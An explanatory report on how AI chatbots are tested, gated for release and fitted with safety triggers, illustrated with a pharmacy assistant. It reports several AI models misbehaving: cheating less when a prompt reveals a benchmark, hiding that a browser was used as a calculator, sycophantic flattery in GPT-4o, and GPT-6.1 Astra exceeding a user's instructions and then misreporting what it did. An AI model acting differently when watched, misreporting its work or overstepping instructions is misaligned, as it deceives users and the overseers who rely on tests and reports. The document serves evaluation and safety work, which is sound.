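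OpenAI offers to pay its testers and says that payment never depends on what they find. But the testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish about unreleased models. The evaluation group METR worked under a similar condition for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies gave METR their most capable internal models and approved which of their non-public information could appear in the report. The lack of a damaging public report is therefore weak evidence that testers found nothing damaging.

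Newer arrangements give outsiders more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December to examine several models, some of OpenAI's private tests and many transcripts of earlier runs. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, can request the removal of non-public information, and bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce can say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused, and its full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

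The pharmacy chain can't learn from any of this whether its assistant gets children's doses right, because the laboratories examine models for other dangers and never see the chain's product. But it can copy the specialists' panel cheaply by asking pharmacists who didn't help build the assistant to bring the hardest questions they get at their own counters.

### Why hard questions do not give a rate

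Testers choose questions that are likely to make a product fail, so the share of those questions it fails is different from the share of customers who will encounter a failure. One share can even rise while the other falls.

A new model can fail less often than the old one in a test but more often in use. Suppose the pharmacy's test has 100 messages about overdoses and 100 ordinary questions about doses. The old model fails on 10 of the overdose messages and 1 of the ordinary questions, while the new model fails on 4 and 2, so the total falls from 11 failures to 6. But if customers ask 1,000 ordinary questions for every message about an overdose, the old model will fail about 10 times in those 1,001 conversations and the new one about 20 times. The new model may still be the better choice, since a missed overdose can kill.

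For years OpenAI has tested new models on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) found that the results did not always match how models behaved in ChatGPT. GPT-5 produced harassing content in response to 24% of the difficult prompts for that category, but in only 32 of every 100,000 replies to real users, a rate about 750 times lower. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, failures on the prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so the test did not detect that the failure rate in real use rose and fell several-fold.

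### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different approach called deployment simulation, which uses an unreleased model to replay old conversations. It has five steps.

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each one off after a message from the user and discard everything that followed.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
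3. An automated audit reads the replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The researchers write grading instructions for each kind of failure, old or new, and fix them so that nobody can adjust them later. Another model applies the instructions to every reply. If it finds 20 failures of one kind in 100,000 replies, the prediction is 20 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rates with their predictions.

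The sample contains common and unusual requests in roughly the proportions that users send them, so nobody has to guess how often each one occurs. The fifth step is just as valuable because it lets a company check whether its forecasts were accurate. Few pre-release safety tests include this check.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four ChatGPT models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Graders looked for 20 categories of failure, from sexual content to lies about what a tool had returned. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out conversations with attached files and all traffic from products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A pharmacy's assistant would be one of those products, so the study's rates are weak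 evidence of how it would behave.

### How good the predictions were

The simplest prediction is whether a failure will become more or less common. Among failures whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. This comparison covers only the kinds of prohibited content for which OpenAI had difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes of that size.

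The gap between 92% and 54% is less dramatic than it looks, because the percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were the perfect scores on extremism, which the study counted as wrong because they predicted no change. Without those three, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. A company also can't know before release which failures will change 1.5-fold, and with small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

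Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one. The table shows two of the best and two of the worst predictions for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies.

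| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helps with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| States facts that its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last failure, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found that their audit would have caught it before that model's release. This is encouraging, but they checked only afterwards, and for only one fairly common failure. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled, reaching 21 times the predicted level.

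Assuming that nothing would change would have given a better forecast for that failure, and the simulation did not beat this assumption overall. The study scored each forecast by how unlikely the actual number of failures would be if the forecast were right. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, mostly because of the two bad predictions in the table. It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. The simulation is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than as a general replacement for last month's figures.

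The timing of the forecasts is another reason for some caution. The researchers registered predictions for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. By then people had been using the model for weeks, though nobody on the team had looked at the results. The predictions for the earlier models were all retrospective.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched those in real use, so any difference had to come from the replay. These differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause of the differences was software that didn't match ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this.

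Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on the world. If the pharmacy replayed last month's conversations with the ordering tool connected, it would send out last month's medicines again. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. At first, a model that compared real and imitated sessions mistook the imitation for the real one only 12% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model could see the original session, the code as it was that day and examples of past tool responses. To do the same, the pharmacy would need each customer's prescription record as it was at the time of the conversation.

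### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

A random sample of conversations usually catches common failures but often misses rare ones. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing it, because the chance that all 100,000 are free of it is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. A sample of a million has a 63% chance, and the pharmacy would need about three million conversations to reach 95%.

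Even a large sample can also miss rare failures. If 3 in 100,000 conversations failed, about one in twenty samples of 100,000 conversations would contain no failures. A chain with two million conversations a year could get a clean result and then have about 60 failures in the first year.

Somebody also has to notice a rare failure once it is in the sample. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000 will raise about 100 false alarms in a sample of 100,000, and a single real failure would be mixed in with them. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect a new kind of failure only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new failures more common than about 1 in 35,000. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages for failures it already knows how to grade.

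These limits would hardly matter for spelling mistakes, but a fatal failure that occurs once in a million conversations would still kill two of the pharmacy's customers a year. The team therefore has to look for such failures directly.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 mentions an overdose, and the safety trigger misses 1% of those. That is one missed overdose per million conversations. A random sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten overdoses and would probably show no misses. If the team instead writes 1,000 overdose messages, it can expect about ten misses, enough to measure the miss rate and study what went wrong. It can then multiply that rate by 1 in 10,000 to estimate how often misses happen in use. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations do a version of this by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

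The estimate is reliable only if the test messages resemble what customers write. If the team writes "I have taken an overdose" 1,000 times in slightly different words, the trigger may catch every one and still miss a customer who mentions the tablets while asking about delivery. Targeted tests also depend on somebody having thought of overdoses. A replay doesn't require anyone to think of the problem beforehand, and may reveal that many customers ask about crushing tablets, but it can't measure what happens once in a million conversations. OpenAI therefore describes simulation as an addition to red teaming and targeted tests.

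### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of written tests is that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, many of them from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The figure for simulated conversations was 5.1%, so these replays looked like real use to the model.

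Recognising a test can change what a model does, though it does not always. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), offers some evidence of such a change from a small experiment on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task, but a company that had tested only with that line would have thought Fable 5.2 far more honest than it was.

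Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for models that most often misidentified the test's purpose in their written reasoning. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the true purpose shifted its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose shifted them in the opposite direction. These findings may fit with the blogger's, because the line in that experiment also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

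A misleading test could therefore make the pharmacy's model look better or worse than it is. The model might treat an overdose message as a test of whether it follows the leaflet, and stick to the leaflet when it should send the customer to a pharmacist. The best precaution is to make tests resemble ordinary use. An invented patient with a believable name, a full prescription record and a question about delivery is much harder to tell from a real customer than one named Test Patient 4, born on 1 January 1900 and taking "Medicine A".

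### Starting without earlier conversations

A company launching its first assistant has no conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tested one substitute, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations called WildChat. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free use of ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish what they wrote. Williams's team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

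Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a given category, they were right 64% of the time; guessing would be right 50% of the time. That is useful to outside researchers who have no better data, but it is a weak basis for choosing a model. The predictions may also be more accurate for OpenAI's models than for others, because WildChat's conversations came from ChatGPT users.

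A pharmacy chain would get less out of WildChat than OpenAI did. General conversations include few questions about repeat prescriptions, and none involve the pharmacy's records or ordering tool. The chain probably has better material, such as emails to its branches, messages from the old web form and notes from phone calls. With proper permission and the names removed, it could give these to the assistant as opening messages and have pharmacists grade a sample of the replies. But people write differently to a pharmacist than to a chatbot, and these messages wouldn't show how customers respond to what the assistant says.

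A staged release can supply the missing conversations. If the first 1,000 customers hold 5,000 conversations with the assistant, the chain can replay them on every later version. The chain would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, but only a 5% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 100,000. It would still rely mainly on the overdose messages its pharmacists wrote by hand for evidence about the rarest and worst failures.

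## What decides whether a product is released?

Suppose the pharmacy chain has finished testing. The overdose trigger missed 12 of 1,000 test messages, the assistant placed no orders against cancelled prescriptions, and the marketing department has booked advertisements for Monday. Somebody has to decide whether 12 misses are too many. The advertisements shouldn't affect that decision, so the chain needs to set a limit on misses before booking them.

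### What a release gate needs

A release review works best when the company sets the criteria before it sees any results, names a person or board who can block the release, and records the risks it accepts.

The chain might decide in January that it will launch only if the trigger misses at most 10 of 1,000 messages. Twelve misses would then prevent the launch, whereas without an agreed number, 12 would probably look close enough. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes the same practice among companies that train the most advanced models, which set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if those safeguards are not in place. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the company concluded its Astra model had reached a threshold for hacking ability that it calls Critical,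 so the model required stronger safeguards.

A team can get around a fixed limit by repeating the test. Suppose the trigger's true miss rate is 1.3%, which is over the limit. It still has about a one in four chance of passing a test of 1,000 messages by missing 10 or fewer. If the team tests the same version three times, with fresh messages each time, the chance of at least one pass is almost 60%. The criteria should therefore specify how many attempts a version gets and require the team to count all of them.

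Someone other than the project manager who promised a launch date should have the power to refuse a release. At the pharmacy, this could be the chief pharmacist. Large developers often split this power. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe dangers such as hacking, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisory group can object to a release, but leadership can overrule it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists internal and external oversight among the features that developers' policies share.

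The record lists the known failures that the company has decided to accept. For example, the assistant may give the wrong delivery day in 1 conversation in 200. The entry would include who accepted this failure, when and why, and the chain's plan to stop the assistant from answering delivery questions if complaints exceed 20 a week. Without the record, a new manager could not tell whether the chain had accepted the failure or overlooked it.

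### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, passed OpenAI's release process even though some testers had doubts. The version released on 25 April was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. According to the second account, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

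The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the ratings may have rewarded flattery.

The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and the small number of users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the test and trial results and released the new version, a decision it called wrong a week later.

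By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and neither fix could undo anything they had done over the weekend because of a bad suggestion.

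OpenAI then changed its release rules. Behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality issues, can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the user trials look good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, offer an early trial to users who want to give feedback, and announce even subtle updates.

More trial users would not have helped much, because they would probably have liked the flattery too. The testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, but the release process had no way to act on unease. If a pharmacist at the chain says that the assistant "sounds too sure of itself", the chain could delay the launch for three days while somebody finds the answers that caused the remark and turns them into a test. Some of these delays will be unnecessary.

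### An automated gate over 38 runs

People at OpenAI used their judgement, but a company can also automate the decision. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes software that did this for a marketing assistant still in internal use. Whenever programmers merged a change into the main version, the software sent the assistant a set of questions and calculated five measures. The study covers 38 runs over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases.

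| Measure | Required for release | Worst result in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected fault | At least 80% | 91.5% |
| Research conversations in which the assistant kept track of the context | At least 90% | 100% |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrive | Under 15 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed, such as refusing to reveal a password | At least 95% | 96% |
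| Answers that cite a source when they need one | At least 80% | 50% |

A version that meets all five requirements goes ahead. If any measure falls below 70% of its target, the gate rejects the version, and an engineer examines anything in between. The study calls a rejection a "rollback", although the version has not yet been released.

The gate passed 36 versions, held none and rejected two. The rejected versions came from the first two runs, in which only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with individual measures removed. Both rejected versions would have passed without the citation measure, but removing the safety measure changed no decisions.

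The study does not show that a gate can do without a safety measure, because the safety score never fell below its requirement and there was no unsafe version to test the measure on. Even if one version in 20 had a safety fault that the tests could detect, 38 independent runs would have about a 14% chance of finding none. The results also do not prove that citations are the best warning of a bad release. The study treats the two versions as severe failures because the full gate rejected them, and it rejected them for their citations.

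The study shows that a company can run a gate like this on every change. The median run took about seven minutes, and each extra question added about six seconds. The study can't show whether the gate protects customers, because the assistant had no customers. It covers only one system, and the question bank grew from 59 to 133 questions during the four weeks, so early and late scores are not directly comparable.

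In a check of 60 answers, two people who did not know the gate's verdicts agreed with each other on 83%, but with the gate on only 67% and 63%. Part of the gap arose because the gate had failed 16 answers for being slow, which the two people could not see from the text. But a language model that judged the same answers also rejected 9 of the 40 that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features.

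The pharmacy chain could use the same structure, but it would need different thresholds. Maiorano suggests raising the safety requirement to at least 99% for healthcare, which matches the chain's limit of 10 misses in 1,000. But under the 70% rule, a version that missed 300 of 1,000 overdoses would go to an engineer instead of being rejected. The citation measure checks only that a source is present, so an answer that cites the right leaflet but misstates the dose would pass.

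The code that decides whether a version passes also needs testing. The simplified version printed in the study treats a low number as bad for every measure, including response time. Run as written, it would reject a product for answering in eight seconds and pass one that took a minute.

### Staged release and rollback

A product that passes the gate can be released in stages. The chain could start with its own staff, then offer the assistant to 5% of customers, then 25%, with a gate before each step. Each stage has to last long enough for failures to appear. A wrong dose is visible in the conversation straight away, but a monthly order that never goes out may not be noticeable for weeks.

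A small release does not always reduce the number of failures before somebody notices. Suppose customers hold 5,500 conversations a day and the assistant gives a wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000. If one wrong dose in ten leads to a complaint, the chain should expect about ten wrong doses by the first complaint. The same ten would take about two days with a full release and about five weeks with a 5% release.

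The smaller release also limits the harm done after the complaint. If the chain needs a day to withdraw the assistant, a full release produces five or six more wrong doses in that time, and a 5% release probably produces none. Pharmacists could also read every conversation in a 5% release, because there are only about 275 a day, and catch the first wrong dose within a day instead of waiting for the tenth. A chain that just waits for complaints gets little of this benefit.

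Rollback means returning to the previous version. It stops further failures of the same kind, but what it leaves behind varies.

| Failure | What remains after a rollback |
|---|---|
| The assistant gave the wrong delivery day | Some annoyed customers, whom the chain can contact |
| It ordered a cancelled medicine | Parcels in the post, which the chain can recall if it knows which orders the faulty version placed |
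| It showed a customer's medical details to a stranger | The stranger still knows them |
| It gave an adult dose for a child | The child may already have taken it |

The chain should demand the strongest evidence before release for failures like the last two, since it can't repair them afterwards.

Rollback can also fail. The old version may depend on a model that the supplier has since retired, or it may not be able to read records that the new version has changed. The chain should practise a rollback before launch. A separate switch for each feature also helps, because staff can turn off answers about doses within minutes and leave reorders running.

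### Current rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI now treats use by its own staff as a separate release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

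The review before staff use matters because the versions employees use can access the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI first tests whether the model tries to get round security restrictions, and replays past coding sessions to see how it behaves. Before public release, the company runs further tests and automated attacks and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also examines the warnings its monitoring raised while staff used the model. The pharmacy could copy this step by having its pharmacists use the assistant for a month and reviewing every answer they corrected.

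Two months earlier, in September 2026, OpenAI had held back a model of its own, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that it could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. Beaumont says the release was delayed, while IANS says it was cancelled.

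The refusal shows that OpenAI's release process can stop a finished model, although the company was under public pressure over safety at the time. Outsiders could not check the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted to know how OpenAI had reached it, and argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

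A safety case could make such decisions easier to examine. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses, and other safety-critical industries already use them. A test can show that the assistant placed no wrong orders in 500 attempts, but the pharmacy would also have to explain in its safety case why that is enough. The pharmacy might claim that its assistant will not cause a patient to receive a cancelled medicine. To support this, it would argue that the ordering tool checks the doctor's own record before every order, and that no order goes out if the record is unavailable. It would need evidence for each statement, such as a test that disconnects the record. A critic could then point out that the pharmacy is assuming doctors enter their telephone cancellations in the record, and ask for evidence of that too.

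OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls full safety cases an aspiration. It says that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Its guidelines concern training runs, so a pharmacy could not use them to decide whether its assistant was ready for customers.

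Anthropic has gone further by pausing the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security can keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The pause is due to last until the company's filters against misuse improve. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) says that Anthropic will use the time for better testing and stronger protection against deliberate misuse.

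The pause depends on a condition rather than a date, so it works like a release gate for all the company's new models. It is separate from Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Ortutay (2026) says in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that this delay was not a response to any specific incident. Product companies that already use Anthropic's released models can keep using them.

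### Learning from the first customers

A company might choose a limited release because some failures appear only in use. Barez points out that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. Delaying release also means that customers who could have had a correct answer at midnight have to wait for the pharmacy to open. If the chain can withdraw a change easily, it may learn more from a small release than from another month of tests.

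*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) presents a mathematical model of release timing that supports part of this argument. A company in the model privately observes the state of its technology and reputation, which drifts up and down partly at random. It can make a cheap, easily reversed patch or a costly pivot, such as a new underlying model, that is harder to reverse. The most profitable policy is to patch when the state falls to a lower threshold, pivot when it rises to an upper one, and otherwise wait. This produces bursts of small patches and occasional large changes, much like the release pattern Buhai sees at AI companies.

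For the pharmacy, the same reasoning suggests that a change to the assistant's greeting needs little evidence, while a tool that alters prescriptions needs a lot. But the model is about what is best for the company, and a patch that costs the chain almost nothing to withdraw may already have caused a child to get the wrong dose. The model also predicts that companies will publish less about performance and safety just before a major release, which is when outsiders most need the information. An outside pharmacist who wanted to warn the chain about a fault would have little information to work from.

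The main objection to learning this way is that the first customers bear the risk, while most of the benefit goes to later ones. Medical trials have the same problem, but their participants normally know they are in a trial and agree to the risks. A customer in the first 5% may not know it. Baronchelli compares the GPT-6.1 decision to a carmaker's, and says nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes it knows sometimes fail.

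That comparison is convincing for known, serious faults, but less so for undiscovered ones, which every new product may have. Inviting volunteers, as OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update, answers part of the objection. Volunteers may be younger and more comfortable with technology than other customers, though, and they can't consent on behalf of a child whose dose they ask about. If the chain excluded questions about children from the trial, it wouldn't learn how the assistant answers them.

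For the most dangerous questions, the chain can test the assistant with real customers by having a pharmacist correct each draft answer before the customer sees it. If the drafts for 3,000 questions about children's doses contained no serious errors, the chain could be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors was below 1 in 1,000. The reviews take pharmacists' time and make customers wait, and pharmacists may grow careless after hundreds of correct drafts. The chain could check for carelessness by including a few drafts with deliberate errors and counting how many the pharmacists catch, as long as a second pharmacist stops any they miss.

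## How do safety triggers in chatbots work, and do they fire when they should?

Once the pharmacy's AI assistant answers customers directly, without a pharmacist correcting each draft, software has to recognise the conversations the assistant should not handle alone, such as those about overdoses. ChatGPT uses safety triggers for similar situations, and outside researchers have tested some of them.

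### From message to response

Suppose a customer types "where's my parcel? took the whole box last night and feel weird". The chain's software first passes the message to an input filter. The simplest kind checks for words on a list, such as "overdose" and "suicide". It works instantly, and anyone can see from the list why it fired. But it would miss this message, which contains none of the listed words, and fire on a harmless question about the overdose warning on a packet of cold remedies.

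A classifier can do better because it can learn that "the whole box" and "feel weird" are a bad sign together. To build one, pharmacists label several thousand messages as worrying or harmless, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its scores match their labels as closely as possible. It will be unreliable on messages unlike the labelled ones, such as those in Polish. The chain could instead give a second language model written instructions to score each message for signs of an overdose. That takes far fewer labelled examples and works better on unusual wording, but each check is slower and costs more.

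The trigger fires if the message scores above the chain's threshold of 0.7. A message that scores 0.55 goes to the model as usual. The model may still detect the danger, because developers train models to respond to signs of distress.

An output filter then checks the model's answer. It can catch an adult dose in an answer about a child, but omissions are harder to catch. "Your parcel will arrive on Thursday" is harmless by itself, so the filter will pass it unless it also checks the customer's message. Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the chain must either make customers wait for the complete check or accept that they may read a few words of an answer before the filter removes it.

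Two filters together miss fewer messages than one, but the improvement is often smaller than multiplying their miss rates suggests. If the input filter misses 5% of overdose messages and the output filter misses 20%, only 1% should get past both. That calculation assumes that the output filter is no more likely to miss the messages that the input filter missed. If a company built both filters from the same English examples, a message in Polish could get past both.

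The chain also has to decide how much of a conversation the filter reads. A customer might mention the tablets in one message and feeling ill ten messages later, and neither message would score highly alone. Scoring the whole conversation can catch the combination, but a short warning sign may barely change the score of a very long text. The safest choice is to score both the latest message and the whole conversation, and to fire if either score exceeds its threshold.

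### What a trigger can do

The mildest response to a safety trigger is to add a message to the screen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) shows that ChatGPT can display a "Help is available" banner with the number for the American crisis line, 988. The chatbot may also suggest a break after long use. On Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot, a question about voter registration or polling places brings up a banner that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting service, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Because the text in these banners is fixed, the model cannot get a telephone number wrong.

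Other safeguards change the answer itself. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for suicide or self-harm instructions and to offer local crisis resources instead. Because this refusal comes from the model's training, it can happen even if no filter flags the request. ChatGPT doesn't refuse requests for pictures of election interference, but it draws them as cartoons so that nobody mistakes them for photographs, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

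A trigger can also switch the conversation to a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations that show signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. The user still gets a reply, so a false alarm does little harm beyond a longer wait.

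The harshest option is to stop the conversation, as OpenAI's checks on GPT-6 Astra can do. This makes sense when somebody is misusing an agent, but it would leave a customer who has just admitted to an overdose without a response.

Finally, a trigger can bring in another person. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, does this in several steps:

1. An adult user names another adult, who has one week to accept.
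2. Automated systems watch for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. When they detect it, ChatGPT displays a warning that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person.
4. A small team of trained reviewers examines the case. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in. It gives the general reason but no part of the conversation.

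An hour may be too long to wait after an overdose, so the pharmacy would need to show the poison helpline immediately and have the pharmacist who reviews the case decide only what happens next.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the chain widens its overdose trigger to look for any sign of self-harm, and 1 in 1,000 conversations contains one. The trigger detects 95% of these conversations and wrongly fires on 1% of the others. That sounds accurate. Over 1,000,000 conversations, however, it produces these results:

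- 1,000 conversations are about self-harm. The trigger catches 950 and misses 50.
- 999,000 conversations are about something else. The trigger fires on 1% of them, which makes 9,990 false alarms.
- The chain receives 10,940 alerts, of which 950, or about 9%, are real.

The 1% applies to a group 999 times as large as the group the chain is looking for, so the false alarms outnumber the real ones. In general, if *r* is the share of conversations about self-harm, *d* the share of these that the trigger detects and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

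*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

With these numbers, the share of alerts that are real is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or 8.7%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to slightly below 1 in 1,000, about the same as the rate of conversations that should trigger an alert.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting these conversations to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because it would otherwise miss too many real cases.

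The table shows what might happen at three thresholds, again for 1,000,000 conversations and with invented detection rates.

| Threshold | Detected | False alarm rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |

The best threshold depends on the response. At the middle threshold, the chain gets about 10.5 false alarms for each real alert, so a response is worthwhile only if it does more than about 10.5 times as much good in a real case as harm in a false one. Showing a helpline number above the normal answer easily passes that test, because the number may save a life and a customer who only asked about pack sizes can ignore it. The chain could even use the lowest threshold for this response, though customers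 who see the number too often may stop noticing it.

Replacing the normal answer with the number is harder to justify, because 9,990 customers would not get the information they asked for, and some might need it urgently. Calling an ambulance or a relative based on the score alone would be indefensible, because thousands of families would receive a frightening message about someone who was well, and some customers would have a private conversation exposed for no reason.

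The chain could ask the pharmacist on duty to read every alert first. With two million conversations a year, 10,940 alerts would arrive over six months, or about 60 a day, of which only five would be real. At five minutes each, reading them would take five hours a day. A pharmacist who has just dismissed ten false alarms may dismiss the next alert too quickly.

A second automated check can reduce the pharmacist's work. Suppose a slower, more capable model rereads the 10,940 flagged conversations, keeps 95% of the real cases and discards 95% of the false ones. About 900 real alerts and 500 false alarms then reach the pharmacist, so nearly two thirds are real. The second check also discards almost 50 real cases, which doubles the misses, but those customers still get some help if the first check has already shown them the helpline number. The chain can therefore set a low threshold for showing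 the number and a higher one for alerting the pharmacist, and leave anything that involves a third person to the pharmacist's judgement.

### How often people talk to ChatGPT about suicide

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

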